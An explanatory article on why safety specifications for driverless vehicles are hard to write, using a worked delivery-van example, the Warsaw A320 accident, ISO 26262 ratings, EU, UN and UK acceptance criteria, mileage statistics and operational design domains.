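# Specifying safety for fully autonomous cyber-physical systems: why it is hard to state what "safe" means when no human is in the loop

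## What a safety specification is, and what the human operator used to supply

A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls physical machinery. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, lunar landers and airliner braking systems. A safety specification states in writing what such a system must do, must not do and may assume in order to count as safe. Designers build the system to meet it, and testers check that it does. For a long time the specification could be incomplete in places, because a trained person at the controls dealt with whatever it left out.

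A fully autonomous system runs without a human operator in the loop. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) defines autonomous systems as systems that can make decisions independently of their operator. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) treats autonomy as a spectrum. At the lower end software advises and a human acts, and at the upper end the system both decides and acts. In practice, full autonomy also means that nobody can take over in time when something goes wrong. The car industry marks this boundary with the automation levels of SAE, an engineering standards body. A Level 3 car needs a human driver available to resume control, whereas a Level 4 car has to rely on its own fallback functions.

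The example here is an invented Level 4 vehicle, a driverless delivery van that works in one city at up to 54 km/h (15 metres per second) with nobody aboard. Staff at a remote centre can respond to its requests, such as for permission to cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry, but they cannot steer or brake it. Engineers call this remote assistance. The van's detector for people is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

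### Requirement, specification and world

The standard account of how a specification relates to the world comes from *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995), which distinguishes between the machine that engineers will build and the environment where people will feel its effects. A requirement states what people want to be true in the environment, and a specification describes how the machine behaves at its boundary with the environment.

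Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The first requirement is that nobody enters without paying, or more exactly that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. A programmer cannot implement this requirement directly, because the machine cannot sense an entry. It can sense a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the barrier. Two facts about turnstiles connect these signals to the requirement. A visitor must push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Software can therefore control entry by controlling the lock. Jackson and Zave accordingly set three rules for a specification. It may mention only things that the machine and the environment share, it may constrain only what the machine controls, and its conditions may depend on the past but not on the future.

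They also insist on keeping wishes and facts in separate documents. For example, the machine has to fulfil the wish that "nobody enters without paying", but it relies on the fact that "nobody can push a locked barrier", which the software can do nothing about.

The two researchers gave the framework its mature form in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave sums up its lesson by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters when it comes to requirements. In symbols:

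W, S ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement, S the specification and W the set of assumptions about the world. The formula means that R must follow logically from W and S together. If the world is as W describes and the machine meets S, then people get what they wanted. Axel van Lamsweerde, another requirements researcher, calls a proof of this a satisfaction argument. His *From Worlds to Machines* adds that the statements in W and S must be consistent with each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so inconsistent statements would "prove" every van safe.

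For the delivery van, a first attempt might run as follows.

- R: the van hits nobody.
- S: when the detector reports a person in the van's path within 35 metres, the van brakes fully until it stands still.
- W: the detector reports every person in the path, and the road grips well enough for the van to slow by 5 metres per second in every second.

The figure of 35 metres comes from the stopping distance. Suppose that half a second passes between the detector's report and the moment the brakes bite. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the van needs

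vt + v²/2a = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres,

which leaves five metres to spare. The argument looks complete, and it is not. Let a child step out from between two parked cars ten metres ahead. The detector reports the child at once, the road grips and the brakes work, so W and S are both true, and the van still hits the child at about 51 km/h. R does not follow.

Three repairs are possible. The first is to add to W the assumption that nobody enters the van's path less than 30 metres ahead, which is false in any city. The second is to add to S a requirement that the van slow down wherever parked cars hide the kerb; at 5 metres per second, on the same figures, it stops within five metres. The third is to weaken R so that the van must avoid only avoidable collisions, which requires a definition of "avoidable". A human driver makes some mixture of these choices on every street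 without writing them down. Most of the scheme's practical value comes from making the choice explicit before the van is on the road.

Teaching material from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) sorts what can go wrong by the letters of the formula. Requirements may be wrong, inconsistent or infeasible. "The van hits nobody" is not enough as R, because a van that stops on a railway crossing satisfies it but may be hit by a train. Assumptions may be missing or incorrect. For example, if wet leaves limit the van's deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 45 metres to stop and reaches a person 35 metres away at about 28 km/h. The specification may be wrong, or the machine may violate it. An S that let the van release its brakes whenever the detector stopped reporting a person would be wrong, because a detector can lose a person for a few frames. A van leaking brake fluid would violate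 even a correct S.

Some of these faults are easier to find than others. Testing the van against S can expose leaking brakes, but it cannot expose a false assumption if the testers set up their track on the same assumption, with dry asphalt and dummies in plain view. Van Lamsweerde therefore recommends taking each assumption, supposing it is false, and looking for circumstances that would make it false. The paper's example is a car whose handbrake releases itself when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when the driver didn't want to move.

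### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in heavy rain. Of the 70 people aboard, one pilot and one passenger died. Software engineers have used the accident in teaching ever since, because the braking logic worked as its designers had specified.

The requirement was, roughly, that the devices that slow an aircraft on the runway should work once it has landed and never in the air. Software cannot sense "landed", so the designers substituted measurable conditions, which are listed in the official accident report (University of Bielefeld transcription, 1996). The ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift, would extend if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than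 72 knots. The engines' thrust reversers needed compression on both sides, regardless of wheel speed. Both rules were based on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway promptly puts its weight on both legs.

That evening it did not. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they carried about 20 knots of extra speed, and they banked right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway at a ground speed of 170 knots. The remaining lift kept the weight off the left gear for another nine seconds, while the aircraft travelled a further 755 metres. The logic released the spoilers and reversers only then, and the wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

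The official conditions show that the load on the left leg held back the reversers, whatever the wheels were doing. Retellings often simplify this. Van Lamsweerde gives the false assumption as "wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway", which fails when tyres skim over standing water, and the slides from CMU give a similar account. Skimming did lengthen the final stretch of the landing.

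The Warsaw accident is strong evidence that a machine can obey its specification while an underlying assumption is false. It is weaker evidence that the false assumption alone would have wrecked the aircraft, as some retellings suggest. Investigators named the decisions of the two pilots as the cause, because they had landed with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots and had not gone around when they still could have. The investigators listed the design of the braking logic and gaps in the operating manual as factors that had affected the crew's actions.

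One finding was that the crew had no means of overriding the lock-out. The pilot tried to brake straight after the first contact with the runway, mistakenly believing that both legs were down, but for those nine seconds the crew could not deploy the spoilers or the reversers. Although two qualified people were in the cockpit, on this one function the aircraft was already a system with no human in the loop.

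### What the driver contributed

Some of the assumptions in W concern people. Van Lamsweerde calls these expectations, which prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as "the driver shall press the acceleration pedal" in order to start. The W for an ordinary delivery van includes many such expectations, for example that the driver will slow down near a school, notice that the brakes feel soft, and pull over when the windscreen ices up. The van's designers rely on these expectations even though most are never written down.

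Removing the driver makes all those expectations false at once. Whoever writes the specification must then either move each one from W into S, as something the machine must do, or give up the part of R that depended on it. This is the main reason a specification for a driverless van is so much harder to write than one for a van with a driver, even when the brakes, tyres and streets are identical.

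When humans operated these systems, licensing covered much of what a specification must now state. Sogokon and colleagues report a view from earlier research on uncrewed aircraft that specifying an autonomous system is closely tied to certifying the human who could otherwise operate it. A driving examiner judges candidates against a personal interpretation of the rules of the road, and a candidate who passes has a large body of judgement that no document contains. Aviation regulators go further and write some requirements in terms of what a pilot of a certain skill can do. Sogokon and colleagues find that such requirements cannot currently be expressed in formal logic. Replacing the pilot with "software of ordinary skill" would not obviously produce a requirement that anyone could test.

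ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, makes this reliance on operators explicit. Under the standard, engineers rate each hazard, meaning a system state that can lead to harm, on three scales. Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that arise in a large share of driving time. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how likely the people involved are to avert the harm by reacting in time. The three scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A, with the least strict development requirements, to D, with the strictest.

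Suppose the van is on a street with people nearby, and its motor keeps driving the wheels after the software has commanded a stop. The harm could be fatal and the situation is common, so the hazard scores S3 and E4, and its rating then depends only on controllability.

| Who can be expected to avert the harm | Controllability | ASIL at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of drivers | C1 | B |
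| At least 90% of drivers | C2 | C |
| Fewer than 90% of drivers, or nobody | C3 | D |

If assessors judge that practically every driver would brake hard and hold the van, the hazard is rated ASIL B. With the driver's seat empty, the same fault in the same street is rated ASIL D. The standard also counts other people's reactions, but a manufacturer would struggle to show that nine in ten pedestrians would jump clear. Remote assistance does not lower the rating either, because the staff cannot brake the van, and at full speed it covers 35 metres in little more than two seconds.

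Burton and colleagues likewise argue that hardware components must be more reliable, because no driver can switch the system off on noticing a fault. Designers can fit a second, independent braking channel to do what the driver's foot did, but that channel is part of the machine, so somebody has to specify when it acts. The driver also used to decide when to give up a journey and where to leave the vehicle. The specification must replace that decision with a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, that the van enters when it cannot continue its task.

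A higher ASIL solves only part of the problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but neither the case of the child between the parked cars nor the braking logic at Warsaw involved one. Sogokon and colleagues use "functional safety" for protection against hardware and software failures, and "nominal safety" for the soundness of a vehicle's decisions when everything is working. Drivers supplied both, but the controllability score covers only how they handled failures. The standard has no comparable figure for the far more frequent occasions when they understood a situation correctly and nothing happened.

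### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues call the resulting shortfall the semantic gap. They define it as the difference between people's intentions for a system, which are often implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification engineers use to build it. They trace the gap to three causes.

A city street is an open environment. It is too varied to describe completely at any moment, and it keeps changing as new kinds of vehicle appear and people adjust their behaviour around driverless ones. For example, pedestrians who learn that a driverless van always yields may start walking out in front of it. The assumption that they wait for a gap, which was true on the first day of service, would then be false because of the service itself.

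The system itself is the next cause. Every type of sensor has weaknesses, so the van carries several types and needs software to reconcile their readings, and some of that software is learned. Engineers can train a detector on examples without defining "person", but they must then show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they never wrote down. Burton and colleagues point out that a learned detector might give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian and then, in the next video frame, which a human could not tell from the last, 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign. According to *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025), the choice of a training set is also a typical place for assumptions about operating conditions to stay implicit. If the training set has no pictures of people in wheelchairs, for example, W contains an assumption about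 wheelchairs that nobody stated.

The last cause is that decisions move from people to the machine. People used interpretation, ethical judgement or a sense of what the law would tolerate to make some of these decisions, such as whether to cross a red light because a police officer is waving traffic through, or which way to swerve when no option is safe. A Level 4 vehicle's specification has to cover what the vehicle does in every situation, including those in which it cannot reach a completely safe state.

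Burton and colleagues conclude from the open environment that a complete specification of the operating environment for urban driving is impossible. They are probably right, but the proof W, S ⊢ R only requires assumptions that are true and sufficient, not a complete description of the city. A van that brakes for any solid object above a certain size, for example, needs no catalogue of pedestrians. The difficulty is knowing which facts the proof needs, and the parked cars show how easily a necessary one can be missed, even in a three-line argument.

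Designers can also make assumptions true by choosing where the system works. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as place, weather, speed and traffic, in which a system is designed to work. If the van stays in its depot when the roads are icy, the assumption about grip is much easier to defend. Burton and colleagues list such restrictions among the current remedies, along with confining machine learning to narrow functions and delegating fewer decisions. They note that restricting the domain reduces functionality, and that backing up learned components with redundant ones adds parts and expense.

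The semantic gap is the difference between a specification and what people intended. Safety needs a stricter comparison, because intentions can be mistaken. A specification gap is the difference between what safety requires in the world and what the specification contains. The A320's designers may have written down precisely what they meant by "landed". If so, there was no semantic gap, but there was still a specification gap for landings on a wet runway in a crosswind.

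Such a gap carries over into the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A million kilometres of flawless braking on dry roads is good evidence that the van meets S, but it provides no evidence about grip on wet leaves. If the safety case is used to argue that the van is safe throughout an autumn, it has an assurance gap, meaning that the stated confidence is greater than the evidence supports.

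Evidence that gaps of this sort cause real faults goes back at least to the uncrewed planetary probes Voyager and Galileo. *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined software errors found during integration and system testing of the two spacecraft. It classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors arose most often from discrepancies between the documented requirements and those the system needed to work correctly, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. In the terms of the formula, the faults were mostly in R, S and W rather than in the coding.

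The study covers only two spacecraft, both NASA projects with unusually careful engineering, and its count of errors found in testing leaves out whatever the tests missed. The engineers caught these errors before the spacecraft entered service, so the study can count as a success for their process. But it does not show that a careful team can find every requirement by the time testing ends. A follow-up, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004), reported that engineers on complex projects such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

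## Deciding how safe is safe enough

No engineer can guarantee that a van will never hit anyone, so the requirement R has to specify an acceptable level of risk or standard of behaviour. Much of the specification depends on this acceptance criterion, including how far the van slows beside parked cars, how much rain keeps it in the depot, and how often its detector may miss a cyclist. Nobody had to write the criterion down as a number for human drivers, because society relied on a driving test and the threat of prosecution instead.

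### Four kinds of criterion

An absolute rate of harm is the easiest kind of safety target to state, for example one death in ten million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers like such figures because they can divide the total among causes. They might allot a tenth to brake failures and half to missed pedestrians, then check each part of the design against its share. The target also doesn't change when human drivers get better or worse. But it doesn't specify how the vehicle should drive, and what it permits depends on the unit. An hourly rate counts time stuck in traffic as safe driving, and it allows more deaths per kilometre at lower speeds. At 30 km/h, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in 300 million km, three times the rate per kilometre at 90 km/h, which is one in 900 million km.

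Another option is to require the machine to cause less harm than the average human driver. If such a machine replaces average drivers, fewer people get hurt, which is what most people want from the technology. But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it may be a modest achievement. The average also varies with the type of road, so a national figure that includes motorways is the wrong comparison for a van on residential streets.

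Comparing the machine with a careful and competent driver excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the benchmark. This benchmark is also similar to the legal standard people already have to meet. However, crash records do not sort drivers by how careful they usually are, so nobody can look up the crash rate of careful and competent drivers.

Finally, a regulator can list required behaviours, such as slowing near parked cars or giving way at crossings. Testers can check these before the van is used in public, and engineers can learn from a failed test what to repair. However, the list is itself a specification, and it can have gaps like any other.

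Regulators have mixed these approaches, as three recent legal texts show.

### Unreasonable risk in EU law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a manufacturer to show that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. It defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations within the ODD. The delivery van would be compared with vans that people drive on similar rounds in similar streets.

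The word "overall" means that everyone's risk is added together, so a fall for one group can offset a rise for another. "Manually driven" does not specify whose driving sets the standard. An annex partly addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles and the state of the art in technology, where such information exists. Accident data mostly describe ordinary drivers, and the regulation does not specify whether their performance or that of careful drivers takes priority.

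A footnote to the annex cites EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and suggests that manufacturers could consider an indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation when they bring a system to market. This rate is not a legal limit, and manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can show that these also lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

The same regulation also requires specific behaviours. At speeds up to 60 km/h in town, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The van in the earlier example fails this second requirement because it loses only 3 km/h before it hits the child. It would need about 21 metres to lose 20 km/h with the same brakes and half-second delay.

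Whether a vehicle passes depends heavily on how far ahead the person appears, and the rule does not set that distance. No vehicle travelling at 54 km/h can slow by 20 km/h before reaching a person who appears one metre in front of it. The regulation cites the test scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, as possible guidance. It also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians whom the vehicle cannot yet see, but gives no speed, so the van's engineers still have to choose how slowly to pass a row of parked cars.

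Two further rules apply regardless of the statistics. If harm to someone is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also may not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the definition of unreasonable risk or the footnote. Its main purpose was to exempt automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, from a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The limit still applies to the delivery van.

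In return, a valet parking system must avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. This is conceivable only at very low speed. The amendment caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires manufacturers to set a lower limit where the car park needs one. Even at 30 km/h, the van's figures give a stopping distance of 11 metres.

The accompanying tests are less strict than the rule. They use a "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler might pass with a larger dummy, unless the approval authority uses its power to add conditions. The duty to avoid all collisions would still cover the toddler, but the test results would be no evidence that the system meets that duty.

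### The UN's competent and careful driver

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

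The UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the rules in June 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, but the UN Regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

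The regulation's general standard requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but it does not specify a crash rate. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks) and reports from vehicles in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

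A fixed test covers only the situations its writers thought of, and a manufacturer can tune a vehicle to pass it. A safety case can address the particular hazards of one van in one city, but it gives the manufacturer a large say in what the standard means.

Proposed guidance on the phrase, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make explicit that manufacturers have a say in what it means. They would explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could model a reference driver, compare the vehicle's behaviour with that of good drivers, or combine the two, and no single approach would be presumed better.

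The choice of method can determine whether the van passes. Suppose the manufacturer models a reference driver who takes a full second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 54 km/h, this driver needs 15 + 225/14, or about 31 metres, to stop. The van needs 30 metres, so it passes. A driving instructor in the passenger seat might still fail it, because a careful driver would not have driven past those parked cars at 54 km/h. Both methods are legitimate ways to interpret "competent and careful", but only the instructor's would protect the child.

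Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised a similar objection to the draft GTR, calling the comparison with a hypothetical human foundational as a general concept but insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could turn into "unreviewed self-attestations". The danger is greater in the United States than in Europe because European authorities approve a vehicle type before sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in afterwards. Consumer Reports therefore wants somebody independent to check manufacturers' claims.

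The American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for comments on the draft in January. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that cannot adopt a GTR must explain why in writing. Discussion has continued since the vote, and in October 2026 NHTSA submitted a document to the UN's expert group. Its potential chapters include safety cases, behavioural competencies and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

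### Britain's turn to behaviours

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on British roads. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

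The draft recounts how hard it was to find agreement. The Law Commissions, official bodies that advise on legal reform, had put forward three options in their earlier review:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who answered that consultation wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions concluded that ministers should choose the standard. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard. Others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

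A further call for evidence in 2025 drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. None of these was a disability group, although principles about vulnerable road users matter a great deal to disabled people. According to the Department for Transport's separate summary of the responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), critics thought that a human benchmark, particularly the average driver, might entrench an unambitious or poorly defined standard. Some proposed that assessors check only for good design, testing and safety engineering before launch, and compare the vehicles with human drivers later, when there was enough data.

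None of this produced a clear definition of "careful and competent". The department also ran six workshops with members of the public, who often found the phrase ambiguous but liked it more when they learned that it meant better than the average driver. They easily described such a driver as someone who anticipates hazards, chooses a speed to suit the conditions and takes care around other people, and they hardly ever mentioned crash rates. The Dutch vehicle authority has chosen a more exact human benchmark for its work on automated lane keeping, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

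The Department for Transport considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Some police forces have had trouble collecting collision data, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Collision figures also become available only after ministers have had to decide whether to let the vehicle on the road. The draft therefore keeps "careful and competent" as the minimum standard and explains it in ten principles, each of which leaves the van's engineers with something to decide.

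| Draft principle: self-driving vehicles should | A question it leaves open for the van |
|---|---|
| 1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | May it cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry? |
| 2. maintain control at all times | How hard may it brake on a wet bend? |
| 3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | How likely must a hidden child be before it slows down? |
| 4. adapt to road and weather conditions | What grip should it assume on wet leaves? |
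| 5. behave predictably | How does it show pedestrians that it is about to pull away? |
| 6. improve road safety for all | How large an increase in risk to one group is disproportionate? |
| 7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk | How much room does a wheelchair user need? |
| 8. interact safely with emergency services | Which hand signals must it recognise? |
| 9. operate autonomously only within their design limits | How early must it notice that fog is closing in? |
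| 10. take account of the territory where they operate | Which drivers, on which streets, are a fair comparison? |

The tenth principle also requires any data on human drivers to come from comparable places and circumstances, and to sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

Behaviours suit the decision ministers have to take, because examiners can observe them before launch. The weak point is the step from behaviour to outcome. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer overall. In W, S ⊢ R, that is an assumption in W. It is reasonable for human drivers, because a person who drives well for an hour in front of an examiner almost certainly knows what a pedestrian is and will still know tomorrow. An hour of good driving is much weaker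 evidence about a learned detector, whose classification of an object can change from one video frame to the next. The principles will therefore need support from evidence about the machine itself.

### Proof by mileage

We cannot instead decide whether to allow the van on the road by letting it drive and counting the deaths, as a short calculation shows.

Assume that the van causes deaths at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of no death in n hours is then e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the r at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

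e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

After n hours without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians often call the rule of three. To lower the bound to the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ per hour, the van must run for 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death. At an average speed of 30 km/h, that is 900 million km. If each van works twelve hours a day, a pilot fleet of 100 would take 68 years. A fleet of 1,500, the most that one type may add in a year under the EU limit, would take four and a half years.

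Even if the van's true rate is 10⁻⁸, ten times better than the criterion, there is a 26% chance of at least one death in 30 million hours. One death raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet must reach 47 million hours before its record supports the same claim.

The calculation also assumes that all hours are alike, whatever the weather. After a substantial change to the software, the earlier hours may no longer count.

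Developers can shorten the wait by counting injuries instead of deaths. If injuries are a hundred times as frequent, a comparable bound takes a hundredth of the hours, which 100 vans could drive in about eight months. But to infer the death rate from the injury rate, developers have to assume that injuries and deaths occur in the same proportion as with human drivers, which may be false. A van that brakes very well for anyone standing up, but sometimes fails to detect a person lying in the road, could cause few injuries, with an unusually high share of them fatal.

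### Waymo's crash record

The best-known evidence from a real fleet comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by the company that covers 56.7 million miles (about 91 million km) without a human driver, up to January 2025. The study compared the cars' crashes per mile with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

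The department also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles. Property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims 92% lower than for the overall driving population. Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because they do not depend on police reports, which miss many minor crashes. However, Waymo supplied the data on its vehicles for both studies, so the two studies are not fully independent.

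These differences are too large for small errors in the baseline to plausibly explain. They are good evidence that this fleet, on the roads it served, injured people far less often than average drivers would have. Their precision depends on the number of crashes behind the percentages. For example, 2 crashes against a predicted 13 is a reduction of 85%, and so is 20 against a predicted 130. If the baseline is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 44% to 98% in the first case and 76% to 91% in the second.

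The record supports much less about deaths. At the delivery van's average speed, 91 million km would take about 3 million hours, a tenth of what the rule of three requires to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, even if nobody dies. The baseline also consists mainly of ordinary drivers, some impaired or distracted. The department concludes only that current deployments do better, on average, than an average human, and adds that the findings concern one operator and may not hold for others, or for Britain. Waymo's figures show that a very low injury rate is achievable, but they cannot show that the van achieves it, because the van has different sensors and software and drives in a different city.

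Consumer Reports wants any broader American framework to require companies to give NHTSA the information needed for such comparisons. Companies would report the distance driven with the system engaged, which is needed to calculate crash rates. They would also report whether remote staff were assisting and whether the vehicle had left its ODD.

### When a better average hides new risk

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to judging these vehicles by an average. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a definition of safety based on risk alone is too narrow once there is no driver, because it must also include the legal and ethical duties that used to fall on the driver. In Koopman's view, a fleet can reduce total deaths and still be unacceptable if it moves risk onto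 a vulnerable group, drives negligently or habitually breaks the law.

To see how risk can move, suppose a country's delivery vans work 100 million hours a year and kill ten people, exactly the EU's indicative rate. Driverless vans then take over all the work.

| People killed in 100 million hours | Vans with drivers | Driverless vans |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the van | 3 | 0 |
| In other vehicles | 4 | 2 |
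| On foot or on bicycles | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The total falls by 30%, so the driverless vans pass a test of overall risk such as the EU's, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists rises by two thirds. Both columns show seven deaths among people outside the van, so the entire improvement comes from having no driver in the van to be killed. The vans would probably fail the sixth British principle, which tells vehicles to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, although the draft does not define "disproportionate". Waymo's figures show no such shift, since injuries to pedestrians and cyclists fell along with the rest. That is a reason to publish results by group, but it is little evidence of how another company's vehicles will perform.

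A courier who runs over a cyclist while reading a message is negligent, even after twenty years of careful driving. Koopman holds that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care. On this view, if the van drives through a crossing because its software ignores people with umbrellas, the manufacturer has done something wrong even if the fleet's average safety record is excellent. Breaking the law is a similar problem. A van that regularly runs red lights at empty junctions may never hurt anyone, but pedestrians can no longer rely on the signal, and no court would accept this from a human driver.

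The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. If driverless vans would kill seven people a year where human drivers kill ten, every year spent perfecting them means three more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled this trade-off for cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they simulated, allowing vehicles on the road when they were slightly safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The Department for Transport makes a milder version of this argument. It declines to set a standard above "careful and competent" because it expects that a higher one would delay deployment and its safety benefits.

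The reply is strong when a mature fleet with a well-established advantage is ready to replace human drivers on a large scale. It is weaker when somebody first has to decide whether to approve the van, because by the rule of three, nobody yet knows that the figure is seven rather than twelve. The immediate stakes are also small. A pilot fleet of 100 vans drives about 438,000 hours a year, so at three lives saved per 100 million hours, holding it back for a year would mean about 0.013 more deaths. The delay would do serious harm only if it also postponed the large fleet that would follow, which depends on how much of the learning has to happen on public roads.

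Koopman's objection also doesn't always require a long wait. Engineers can often reduce the risk to one group by making the vans drive more slowly near parked cars or leave more room for cyclists, though this slows deliveries. Proving the result is harder. Human drivers killed three pedestrians and cyclists per 100 million hours. To show from driving hours alone that the vans kill no more than that, the fleet would need to drive 100 million hours without one such death, which would take 1,500 vans about fifteen years.

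The van's R therefore needs a limit on total harm, a separate limit on harm to people outside the van, and a set of behaviours that the van must show however well it performs on average. Only the behaviours can be tested directly before the first delivery. At first, the claim that the van will stay within the two limits has to rest on argument and on assumptions about the streets, weather and people it will meet.

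## Stating the conditions in which the system may operate

Engineers write down most of their assumptions about streets, weather and traffic in the operational design domain. This turns a doubtful assumption into a condition the van can check. The proof that W and S together imply R then has to hold only inside the domain, but S must also require the van to stay there.

### Writing the domain down

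ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for describing operating domains, mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It sorts operating conditions into three groups: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, including types of road, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions, and temporary structures such as those at road works. A traffic light counts as scenery because it stays in place even though it changes. Environmental conditions include weather, light, particles in the air and the quality of the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

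A domain definition can include a condition, exclude it, or permit it only in combination with others. ISO also wants objective boundaries. The van's engineers and the city's inspectors could disagree about whether drizzle counts as "light rain", but they can use a rain gauge to check whether 5 millimetres have fallen in an hour. A short domain for the delivery van might look like this.

| Condition | Permitted | How the van checks |
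|---|---|---|
| Streets | Mapped city streets with a speed limit of 60 km/h or less; no tunnels or railway crossings | Position on a stored map |
| Road surface | Up to 54 km/h where the van can slow by 5 m/s²; up to 43 km/h where it can slow by only 3 m/s²; excluded below that | Estimate from temperature, rain and wheel slip |
| Rain and snow | Rain up to 5 mm per hour; no snow | Rain sensor, camera |
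| Air temperature | Above 3°C | Thermometer |
| Visibility | At least 60 metres | Range of the laser scanner and cameras |
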